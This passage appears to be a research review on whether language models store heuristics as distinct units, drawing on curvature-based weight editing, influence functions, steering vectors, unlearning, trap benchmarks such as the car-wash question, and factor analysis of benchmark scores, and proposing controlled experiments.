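Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sort a model's weights by how widely different texts use them. Their measure is the curvature of the loss. Training brings the weights $\theta$ near a low point of the loss, where a small step of size $\epsilon$ in a direction $d$ raises the loss by roughly

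$$L(\theta + \epsilon d) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, d^{\top} H d$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, and $d^{\top} H d$ is the curvature in direction $d$. The weights can move much further in a low-curvature direction than in a high-curvature one before the change noticeably raises the loss.

Earlier studies associated memorization with high curvature, because a model that knows a passage word for word can lose it after a tiny change. Merullo and colleagues point out that memorization is associated with low curvature when curvature is averaged over many texts. Each memorized passage depends on its own directions, which hardly matter for other passages. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and 0 for the rest, while another has a curvature of 2 for every text. The averages are 0.1 and 2. Averaging therefore makes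 directions that few inputs use look flatter than directions that many inputs share.

Nobody can compute $H$ in full for a model with billions of weights, so they approximate it for one weight matrix at a time with a method called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations entering each matrix $W$ and the gradients at its output, which measure how strongly the loss depends on that output. The activations yield a set of input directions $v_j$, each with a number $\mu_j$ for how heavily typical text uses it. The gradients yield output directions $u_i$, each with a number $\lambda_i$ for how much typical predictions depend on it. The matrix is then a sum of simple pieces:

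$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

The coefficient $C_{ij}$ is the size of a piece, and $\lambda_i \mu_j$ is its estimated curvature. To edit the model, Merullo and colleagues keep the highest-curvature pieces that together account for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the others to zero. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

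### What survives the edit

The edited model could no longer reproduce most of the passages it had memorized, but it scored nearly as well on logic tests as before. For each example, the table gives the percentage of answers that were correct or of passages reproduced exactly.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4 → 81.2 |
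| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0 → 72.0 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the page: 78.0 → 64.8 |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5 → 44.7 |
| Memorized passages | 3–16% | Passages from the training text: 99.9 → 3.4 |

The edit reduced performance more on arithmetic than on recall of facts. Among varied reasoning tests, scores fell most on object counting (from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent) and multi-step arithmetic (from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent). In one school problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote word-for-word identical solutions up to the last sum, 20 + 80 + 160, where the original answered 260 and the edited model answered 220.

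This deficit fits the idea that a model calculates with many narrow rules, but it also fits a single number code shared by all sums. A neuron that promotes results from 150 to 180 plays no role in most texts, so the directions it depends on should have low average curvature. The same would be true of a shared number code, which most texts wouldn't use either. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they removed could belong to a precise and sophisticated structure instead of narrow patterns. Their method measures how rarely general text uses a direction, which doesn't show how many kinds of sum use it.

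Arithmetic may also be fragile because it demands an exact answer. A small disturbance that turns 260 into 220 makes a solution wrong, but a Boolean expression has only two possible values, so a disturbed model can still pick the right one. Exactness can't be the whole explanation, since the score for sorting words alphabetically, which also requires an exact answer, stayed at 13.6 per cent, although that score was low to begin with.

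Arithmetic and recitation both depend on low-curvature directions, but not necessarily on the same ones. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with a method that trains a mask over individual weights to make the model forget chosen passages. The mask reduced exact recitation of similar passages to 6 per cent and left the GSM8K score at 61.0, compared with 44.7 after the curvature edit. It was much less effective on famous quotations, of which the model still completed 60 per cent, compared with 16 per cent after the curvature edit. A model can thus lose many memorized passages and keep most of its arithmetic, so the similar curvature is no reason to think that it does arithmetic by recalling memorized answers.

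### Why removing weights can help

The higher score on Boolean expressions has a precedent in the earlier finding that removing selected components from a trained model's weight matrices can improve its reasoning about a prompt. *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* attributes this improvement to the removal of "global associations", which link words regardless of context and tend to be stored in particular components, especially in feed-forward layers. For example, a model may read that Anna handed the key to Tom and then have to answer who has it. If the model strongly associates keys with locksmiths, that association competes with the correct answer, and removing it can help the model answer "Tom". The paper studies the effect in a two-layer transformer, a toy model of associative memory and the Pythia models.

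A global association is a crude heuristic, since it often predicts the next word correctly but fails in predictable ways when the context calls for a different word. Trimming could therefore improve reasoning by removing a bad heuristic, without changing the mechanisms the model uses to reason. The curvature edit may have a similar effect, but the published example of an improved Boolean answer gives little support for this. The edited model correctly concludes that "False or not (True) and False" is false, but it first wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, just as the original model did.

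### Tracing an answer back to documents

A second way to test whether heuristics are more like memorized facts or general reasoning is to trace which training documents influence a model's answers. If the model recalls an answer, a few documents containing that answer should have a large influence, whereas if it applies a rule, many documents that use the rule should each have a small influence. Those same documents should also influence its answers to many other questions.

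The direct test would be to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. That would take a complete training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. If $f$ is the log-probability of the answer and $L(x)$ is the loss on document $x$, the influence of the document is

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

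The last two factors, with the minus sign, estimate how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. The first factor converts that shift into a change in the log-probability of the answer. $H$ is again the curvature of the loss. The formula uses its inverse because the same push moves the weights further in flat directions than in curved ones. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) made the estimate practical for language models with up to 52 billion parameters by using EK-FAC, a refinement of the approximation described above.

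Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, they asked both models to find the slope of a line through two points. They also asked one model to do two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7 and the other to solve linear equations. For every question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence on the model's answer, including its written steps.

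They found that a document's influence on one slope question predicted its influence on other slope questions well. The same held within the other types of reasoning question, in three of the four combinations of model and type. Influence was mostly uncorrelated between questions of different types. It was also uncorrelated between most factual questions, and each factual question depended largely on its own set of documents. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones.

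Ruis and colleagues also searched the 500 most influential documents for each question and found the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer twice with the smaller model, which they report as 7.4 per cent, and never with the larger. For the slope questions, they instead found the method, for instance a JavaScript function that divides the difference in $y$ between two points by the difference in $x$. Documents with such a formula or program were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

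Ruis and colleagues call what the models take from these documents "procedural knowledge", or knowledge of how to reach a solution. The finding is relevant to heuristics because this knowledge is broader than a single fact but narrower than general reasoning. A document about slopes helped with slope problems in general but not with two-step sums. However, the slope formula is a full algorithm, and the experiment didn't include any rules of thumb.

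Later work has approached the same idea by changing the training data. Two studies use *procedural data*, which is text generated by explicit algorithms. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular types of procedural data improve particular algorithmic abilities, which agrees with the narrow transfer between slope problems. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains briefly on procedural data before ordinary text and reports benefits in language, code and mathematics. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to fine-tuning data and also found wider transfer, with difficult mathematics examples and easy programming examples improving reasoning in both fields. These results suggest that a document can teach both a narrow procedure and something more general.

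### How far to trust the rankings

Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They think it unlikely that the decisive documents for reasoning were too rare to appear in it, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the individual steps, but these were not among the influential documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found such answers lower in the influence ranking. They found a complete answer for only one of the 20, so the comparison with facts relies mainly on answers to single steps like 7 − 4 = 3.

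The method may be weakest at those steps, according to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and rules, so that they knew which documents had taught each one, and then tested whether influence methods could find those documents. EK-FAC found 70 per cent of the documents when each fact appeared in one document, and 45 per cent when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. For rules, such as one that sends a vehicle to a particular queue depending on whether it has stalled, no gradient-based method found more than 32 per cent.

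The contrast between facts and reasoning steps could come partly from the model's confidence in each token. If a model gives the correct next token in a document a probability of $p$, the usual loss produces a gradient proportional to $1 - p$. A model that gives the 3 in "7 − 4 = 3" a probability of 99 per cent therefore produces almost no gradient at that token, even if it learned subtraction from documents like this one. It probably gives a lower probability to the year a particular library opened, so a document with that fact would score higher. Yu and colleagues removed the factor $1 - p$ and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Repeating the slope and arithmetic experiment with this correction would show whether documents with the answers move up the ranking.

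Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions perform poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates matched only weakly the measured effects of removing or reweighting the training data.

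Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) object in *Under the Influence* that earlier experiments, including those of Ruis and colleagues, never verified that high-ranking pretraining documents have the property that matters. They trained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern or state a certain fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences, up to 86 per cent had the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 35 per cent mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. Many of the rest were indirectly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee", for example, could support "the boy hurt himself".

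These objections weaken one of Ruis and colleagues' two main results more than the other. The absence of answers from the top 500 documents is weak evidence, because the method tends to miss what a model has learned from many sources. The correlation between questions of the same type is more secure. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, the correlation mostly disappeared. When they removed high-ranking documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it, accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents. But, as they note, some of the correlation seems to reflect how solutions lay out their steps.

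### A direction between recall and reasoning

Researchers have also looked for the difference between memory and reasoning in a model's internal state just before it answers. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked GPT-4o to score exam questions from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and added other tests that clearly belong to one type. They computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's states on the reasoning questions and on the memory questions. In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this vector separated the two types across subjects, answer formats and languages.

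Adding the direction improved most reasoning scores, and subtracting it improved most memory scores. Llama-3-8B rose from 24.2 to 33.5 per cent on the exam questions that required reasoning, and Mistral-7B from 20.8 to 21.7. Hong and colleagues chose the sign for each type of question and tuned the strength on separate examples, so the models didn't have to select the mode themselves. When they weakened the direction, accuracy fell more on GSM8K problems with changed numbers than on the original problems, which they suspect the models had partly memorized.

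In one experiment, they took 184 questions that Llama-3-8B got wrong and whose activations lay on the "wrong" side of the line, and moved the activations to the other side. Accuracy rose from 0 to 21 per cent. This is less impressive than it looks, because they had selected only wrong answers, so any disturbance that changed the answers could have corrected some of them.

The difference between the two types is a matter of degree. In Llama-3-8B, a question's position along the direction closely matched the score GPT-4o gave it, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. In Mistral-7B, the correlation was 0.75. Programming tasks lay near the middle, which Hong and colleagues interpret to mean that these tasks need both memory and reasoning.

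GSM8K lies clearly on the reasoning side here, yet its scores were among those that fell most when Merullo and colleagues removed the rarely shared directions. Both teams studied OLMo-2 7B, so a difference between models can't explain this, but they measured different stages of the work. Hong and colleagues read the activation at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, while the curvature edit changed weights that the model uses at every later step. In the sheep problem, the edited model's plan was still correct, and only the final sum was wrong. The decision to use a heuristic could likewise depend on widely shared directions, while the calculation it calls for depends on narrow ones.

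Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for separate parts instead of a direction. They compared activations on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, including puzzles about the grammar of little-known languages. They then disabled the parts that seemed to specialise in one type. Disabling the recall parts lowered recall by 15 per cent and reasoning by 2 per cent, while disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by 14 per cent and recall by 3 per cent. Disabling random parts lowered each by about 2 per cent.

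With 30 questions of each type, a loss of 15 per cent amounts to four or five answers. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the method described uses only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The paper also places reasoning mainly in the later layers, but its repeated checks classified only layers 1, 2 and 18 as reasoning layers. Even if the results are accurate, the experiment separates only part of each ability, because most of the performance survived each removal.

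### A third kind or a sliding scale

The correlations between slope questions are the best argument for treating heuristics as a separate category, broader than facts and narrower than general reasoning. Knowledge of slopes helps with a whole class of questions but with little outside it. If heuristics were facts, we would expect each slope question to have its own documents. We would expect the correlations to extend to sums and equations if heuristics were part of general reasoning.

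The curvature results don't fit this picture well. If heuristics were a third kind between facts and reasoning, arithmetic should lose less than facts do when an experimenter removes the rarely shared directions, but it lost more. Facts aren't uniform either. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation and arranged them roughly by how common they are in text. Accuracy on the most common, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent. A very common fact was therefore more robust than ordinary addition. We would expect this if there were no separate kinds of knowledge, only a continuum ordered by how many texts use each piece.

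Abilities can be of distinct kinds even when test scores vary smoothly. A GSM8K score combines reading, planning and calculation, and a test that draws on both robust and fragile abilities will give an intermediate score even if each ability is entirely one or the other. The same objection applies to the graded positions that Hong and colleagues found, because a question that needs one fact and one inference would fall between pure recall and pure reasoning.

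The continuum also leaves out whether a direction applies to many different cases or only one, which matters for heuristics. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions a certain chief executive, and one in 10,000 contains a multiplication by 9. The directions for a fact about the executive and for the rule "multiply by 10 and subtract" could then have the same average curvature, because curvature measures how widely texts share a direction. Yet the rule would be a common cause, in Evans's sense, of a whole class of products, while the fact concerns only one person.

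The evidence so far therefore favours describing the weights as a continuum, though this doesn't mean that heuristics and facts are the same thing. A heuristic's place on that continuum also depends on the texts used to measure it. "Check a small case first" is rare in ordinary writing and common in mathematical solutions, so the directions behind it could look flat when measured on ordinary writing and curved when measured on solutions. An experimenter could test this with Merullo and colleagues' method by estimating the curvature twice for the same model, once on general text and once on worked solutions, and comparing which reasoning habits survive each edit.

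## How to tell a stored heuristic from a better general skill

Suppose a model learns from worked solutions that start with a small case, and its score on a mathematics test rises from 44 to 62 per cent. It may have learned the heuristic "check a small case first", or it may have become better at mathematics in general because the solutions were careful and well organised. We can't tell which from the score, because it is an average over many problems and either change could produce the same average.

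In an example with invented figures, models A and B take a test before and after training. Some problems fit the heuristic. For example, if every guest at a party shakes hands with every other guest, two guests make 1 handshake, three make 3 and four make 6, and this pattern leads to the answer for 50 guests. Other problems have nothing to do with the heuristic, such as finding the slope of a line through two given points. The rest are traps, where the heuristic leads to a wrong answer. One trap asks for the largest number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points marked on it. Two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31.

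| Problems (invented figures) | Model A, before → after | Model B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 40% → 70% | 40% → 60% |
| Unrelated | 50% → 51% | 50% → 65% |
| Traps | 60% → 35% | 60% → 72% |

On a test with seven fitting problems for every five unrelated ones and no traps, both models improve from 44 to 62 per cent. On a test with equal numbers of all three kinds, A improves from 50 to 52 per cent and B from 50 to 66 per cent.

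### Where a rule helps and where it misfires

Model A gains 30 points on problems where small cases help, gains almost nothing where they are irrelevant, and loses 25 points where they mislead. We would not expect an improvement in a general skill, such as keeping track of quantities, to follow the limits of the rule this closely or to make the circle problem harder. Model B improves on every type of problem, including those where small cases mislead, as we would expect from better general skill.

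Checking A's mistakes could overturn this reading. If A now extends patterns from small cases, its new wrong answers should be the ones that rule produces, such as 32 for six points. If they are scattered, the loss on traps has another cause. Perhaps training made A's solutions shorter, which hurts on problems that need longer ones. The gain on fitting problems would then need another explanation too. Many of them are about counting, so A may have become better at counting. An experimenter could check this with fitting problems from algebra or geometry.

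Model B is harder to judge. It may have learned the same heuristic along with a good rule for when to use it, which stops it from trusting a pattern after only five cases. If an experimenter switches off whatever makes B try small cases, and B loses its gain on problems that fit the heuristic but keeps its other gains, then part of its improvement came from a heuristic. B may also have learned a dozen different heuristics that together cover most of the test, and traps for one would not expose the others. Comparing problems that fit a heuristic with traps for it therefore works best when the model applies the heuristic too widely.

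The comparison also says nothing about storage, because a stored unit and a distributed disposition could both produce Model A's scores.

### From shared words to the car wash

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models rely on shared words when they judge if one sentence follows from another. That rule usually works, but it fails for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which use the same words but don't imply each other. Models that did well on the standard test mostly failed on such pairs.

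In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested models on familiar tasks with an assumption changed. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 26 + 35 is 62 rather than 61. The models usually did better than chance but clearly worse than on the ordinary versions. A drop like this suggests that part of the skill is tied to the familiar case. But even people who understood carrying perfectly would make more mistakes in base 9, because they have had less practice with it.

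MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark, makes two altered versions of each question. Both barely change the wording, but the original method still works after the "simple" change and fails after the "hard" one. Qwen3-8B solved 96 per cent of the original problems, 94 per cent after the simple change and 84 per cent after the hard one. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning solved 62, 58 and 31 per cent. The models may do worse because they keep applying the old method, but the new problems may also just be harder. Counting how many wrong answers match the result of the old method would help to separate these explanations.

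The best-known recent trap, which spread online in February 2026, is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. "Walk if it's near" is a good rule for most errands, so the question tests whether a model can set it aside.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even the right answer is ambiguous, because a model may have learned a second crude rule, that driving is the safe answer to such questions. They therefore test models on pairs of questions. In one version a hidden requirement applies, as when the car needs washing. In the other a small edit removes it, as when the customer only wants a gift card from the car wash. If $p_A$ is the probability that the model acts on the requirement when it applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it does so when the requirement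 is absent, the model's selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always recommends driving has a perfect $p_A$ but a selectivity of zero.

On 100 pairs that human raters had checked, all ten models acted on an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest $p_A$, 1.00 after rounding, but it also acted on an absent requirement in 18 per cent of cases, so it ranked fourth in selectivity. GPT-5.4 had a $p_A$ of 0.92 and a $p_R$ of 0.31, which gives a selectivity of 0.61, compared with 0.87 for the raters. The models also still made the original error. When an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash, they acted on the requirement in only 73 per cent of cases on average, compared with at least 92 per cent for other kinds of requirement.

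Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" as the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For a trip to a coffee shop, the preference for walking fell smoothly. For a trip to wash the car, the curve had nearly the same shape but was lower by a roughly constant amount, whereas a model that fully respected the need to bring the car would prefer driving at every distance. Six of the models began to prefer driving to the car wash only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away.

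This behaviour looks like two tendencies that add up, rather than a rule that is either on or off. We may therefore learn more from a trap question about the balance between a heuristic and whatever opposes it than about whether the model has the heuristic. Li and colleagues stress that their results describe answers, not mechanisms, so each tendency could still have its own part of the network.

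Their work also includes a real case in which the overall score rose while the score on one type of prompt fell. They told Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions before answering each of 500 prompts. The share it answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 51 to 58 per cent. The whole gain came from prompts without a hidden requirement, where the share rose from 28 to 58 per cent. On prompts with a hidden requirement, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 67 to 57 per cent.

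Other new sets of trap questions lack such pairs. *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40 per cent on questions with hidden physical requirements and concludes that models fall back on surface heuristics. That is plausible, but without a matching question that has no such requirement, even a high score would not have shown that a model noticed the requirement. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) uses questions that seem to call for a calculation but have a physically impossible premise. It excludes any question with a separate task that a model could complete while overlooking the impossibility, so a model can't earn credit for correct arithmetic alone.

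### Do scores rise together?

If models differ mainly in one general ability, a model that does well on one test should do well on most others, whereas if they differ in which heuristics they have, a model's scores should vary from skill to skill. Researchers examine this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between test scores. It comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor to explain the pattern.

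Language models show this pattern strongly. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 entries with complete scores, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and a standard test for the number of factors supported only one. Some of these entries are the same model at different reasoning settings.

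The shared factor partly reflects how new or large the models are. Zhu found that it follows release date closely. In an analysis with three factors, correcting for date lowered the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no change. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 reasoning tasks on a leaderboard of open models. Correcting for model size lowered it to 0.48.

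Kearns concludes that the dominant factor, which accounts for 72 per cent of the common variation, is largely a stand-in for model size. But how scores are measured seems to matter at least as much, so the same leaderboard can seem to reflect one main ability or several. After a transformation that allows for guessing and for the ceiling at 100 per cent, the largest factors had shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, even when the analysis had no term for model size.

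Nor does a general factor imply a general skill. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes a statistical summary of test scores from a single capacity that causes them, and recalls the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson's argument that overlap between tests can produce the summary without the capacity. Suppose there are 100 heuristics, each model has a random selection of them, and each test depends equally on a random 60. Two tests then share about 36 heuristics, and the correlation between their scores is about

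$$r = \frac{36}{\sqrt{60 \times 60}} = 0.6$$

This is close to the average that Kearns measured, although these imaginary models have no general ability at all.

Some results also suggest that benchmark scores reflect more than one factor. When Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and tool-using work from the other benchmarks, three factors explained 81 per cent of the variation and a simple average explained 77. The simple average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall. Krakauer reports that the main component's share of the variation on four benchmarks fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after reasoning models appeared, but the later group has only four models.

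These benchmarks all test much more than a single heuristic, and the models differ in data, size and design. Copies of one model trained with different random seeds would make a better comparison. If the rule about small cases is a common cause of success on the problems where it applies, copies that do better on one of these problems than their overall ability predicts should tend to do better on the others too. Influence functions showed a similar link between slope questions within a single model.

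### How skills arrive and how they go

Evans's two learners differed in how they gained and lost their knowledge, and researchers can look for the same difference during training. A network might learn a rule suddenly and improve at once on every problem the rule covers, while it builds a general skill slowly. Michaud and colleagues describe earlier experiments showing that small networks do sometimes learn in jumps. On simpler versions of their switch puzzle, a network's loss stayed level for a long time and then dropped sharply. When some tasks were rarer than others, the network learned the rarer ones later, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly, so a smooth curve for a whole test can hide many sudden gains.

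Sudden gains can also be misleading. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model's reliability on each step rises from 70 to 80, 90 and 99 per cent. Its success rate on the whole problem then rises from 3 to 11, 35 and 90 per cent. The late jump could look as if the model had learned a new rule, although it only became a little more reliable at every step. Heuristics can also develop gradually, as the arithmetic neurons in Pythia-6.9B did. How suddenly performance improves therefore matters less than which problems improve at the same time, especially problems of a kind the training text never included.

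Unlearning offers a more direct test, because an experimenter can choose which ability to remove from a trained model while trying to keep the others. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), unlearning lowered a model's score on short Python problems from 69 to 21 per cent, while its GSM8K score stayed at about 74 per cent. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) targeted mathematics, Python coding and the comprehension of particular languages. The better of its two methods reduced the targeted skill by more than 80 per cent of its original score, and for most targets it reduced the other skills by less than 10 per cent of theirs.

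These results are weaker evidence about storage than they seem. The better method in that experiment uses feed-forward activations to recognise the kind of question asked, and makes the model abstain from answering the unwanted kind. This works because coding questions produce different activations from other questions, but the model may still have the ability to code when it refuses.

Removing material from reasoning models tends to cause wider damage. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that an established unlearning method could suppress the final answer while the written reasoning still revealed it, and that unlearning often weakened the model's reasoning in general. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which studied models that handle both images and text, reports that every weight-changing method it compared reduced reasoning ability,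 although none of them targeted reasoning. These results fit the view that many tasks use the same weights for reasoning, but they could also result from methods that change more weights than necessary.

Coding and mathematics are whole fields, so unlearning them doesn't show whether a single heuristic can be removed without affecting the rest. For the small-case rule, an experimenter would have to train the model out of the habit and then ask it directly how many handshakes three guests make. If it still answers correctly, it has lost the habit but kept the ability. The experimenter could then train it a little more on unrelated mathematics. If the habit comes back quickly, unlearning had only suppressed it.

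### Can a model state the rule it follows?

A model may be able to describe a rule it learned in training, even if the training never named the rule. Betley, Bao and colleagues tested this in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on economic decisions in which the right choice was always the riskier one. The model then described itself as inclined to take risks, although no training example contained such a description.

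A similar test could train a model on solutions that use small cases but never mention the habit, then ask it how it approaches a counting problem. If the model has learned the heuristic, it should mention small cases more often than it did before training, and it might also say that the approach can fail. We wouldn't expect this increase if the model had only improved in general skill. The answer can't show whether the heuristic is a stored unit or a distributed disposition, since a model could describe either one.

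A model can state a correct rule without using it to produce its answers. A model that had memorised its products of 9 might say that it multiplies by 10 and subtracts the original number, because its training data described that trick. This explanation would fit its answers but not how it found them. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, not the table-like features they had found inside it.

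Even in the experiment with risky choices, the description and the choices could both result from some broader change in the model, with neither causing the other. An experimenter could train the model further to claim that it avoids risks and see whether its choices change. If they don't, the description and the choices have at least partly separate causes.

### Heuristics on the page and in the network

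Researchers can also count how often heuristics appear in written solutions. *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a coding scheme based on research into how people solve mathematical problems. It has eleven families of heuristics, including working backwards, splitting a problem into cases, arguing by contradiction and experimenting with particular cases. A language model divides each solution into steps and gives every step one or more labels, or marks it as routine. The label depends on the step's purpose, since a small calculation may explore a pattern, check a conjecture or carry out a method already chosen.

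Four people coded 48 solutions by hand to check the automatic labels. The best automatic coder reached an F1 score of 77 per cent against the human labels, and Song and colleagues' default coder reached 70 per cent. F1 combines the share of a coder's labels that are right with the share of the human labels it finds, so both coders made a fair number of mistakes.

They used this scheme to re-examine MATH-Perturb. For each problem, they measured how much the mix of heuristics in a model's solution differed between the original and each of the two changed versions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). For Qwen3-8B, the average difference was 0.043 after the simple change and 0.066 after the hard one, and the difference was also larger after the hard change for the other five models. The models therefore didn't just repeat the same heuristics when a problem needed a new method. But some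 of the difference may come from failed attempts, because a model that gets stuck will probably check more and try more cases. Comparing only correct solutions would remove this effect.

Song and colleagues also compared four base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models' correct solutions mostly had a mix of heuristics already found in the base model's correct solutions. This agrees with the hybrid-model experiment, in which such training seemed mainly to improve the selection of existing behaviours. But eleven families of heuristics are a coarse measure, because a model could learn a new way of using particular cases without changing the share of steps in that family.

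*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) applied a broader scheme of 28 elements, such as setting goals and backtracking, to 192,000 solutions from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. Nearly every element appeared in the models' solutions, but the elements predicted correct answers less well in models than in people. When the researchers told the strongest models which sequence of steps successful solutions follow, their accuracy on loosely defined problems rose by 9.7 percentage points, but the same guidance made weaker models worse. The strongest models could evidently carry out steps they didn't choose on their own, so a heuristic missing from a model's solution may still be one the model has.

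A model may write out a small case without relying on it. For example, it may write "let me try three guests", count 3 handshakes and then use a formula for 50 guests that it would have recalled anyway. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their labels describe the text and may not reflect the reasoning inside the model. To test whether the small case matters, an experimenter could stop the model after this step, change the 3 to a 4 and let it continue. If the final answer changes in line with the false count, the small case contributed to it. If the answer is still 1,225, the model may have ignored the small case, or noticed the error and silently corrected it. The experimenter would need to try many different alterations to tell which.

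### One heuristic and a matched control

Song and colleagues ran a training experiment that comes close to a combined test. They trained three models by reinforcement learning with two different prompts, keeping the problems and rewards the same. One prompt told the model to plan its solution. The other also listed the eleven families and told the model to choose a heuristic and explain why it applied before each major step. All the models then took the same tests with an ordinary prompt. Average scores were 1.1 to 7.0 points higher after training with heuristics than after training with planning alone.

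The largest difference is partly due to a weak control. Training with planning alone lowered DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B's average score from 46.9 to 42.8 per cent, while training with heuristics raised it to 49.8, only 2.9 points above the original model. The prompt also covered eleven families at once, so the models may have learned particular heuristics, a better sense of when to use them, or a more orderly way of working.

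A sharper experiment would teach one heuristic and compare the result with controls that have improved equally overall. The experimenter takes a base model that rarely checks small cases and trains several copies on solutions that begin by checking one. Other copies train on solutions to the same problems that are equally long but use different methods. The experimenter saves every copy at regular intervals and compares the groups at the point where each has gained 10 points on a separate test, which mixes problems that suit the heuristic with unrelated ones. This test should contain no traps, or the copies with the heuristic might never reach the target. Because the overall gain is equal at that point, it can't explain a difference between the groups. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would also help, because in Michaud and colleagues' small networks the separation between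 skills depended on the initial weights.

The final tests must use new problems, because a model that answers 31 to the famous circle puzzle may have memorized the answer. For each trap, the experimenter should write down in advance the wrong answer that the heuristic would produce. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the copies that learned from small cases.

| Test | Heuristic as a stored unit | Heuristic as a distributed disposition | Better general skill |
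|---|---|---|---|
| New problems | Fitting problems improve most, and traps bring the predicted wrong answers | The same | Fitting problems, unrelated problems and traps all improve |
| Differences between copies | Scores on fitting problems vary together | The same | Scores on all problems vary together |
| Self-report | The model mentions small cases more often | The same | No particular change |
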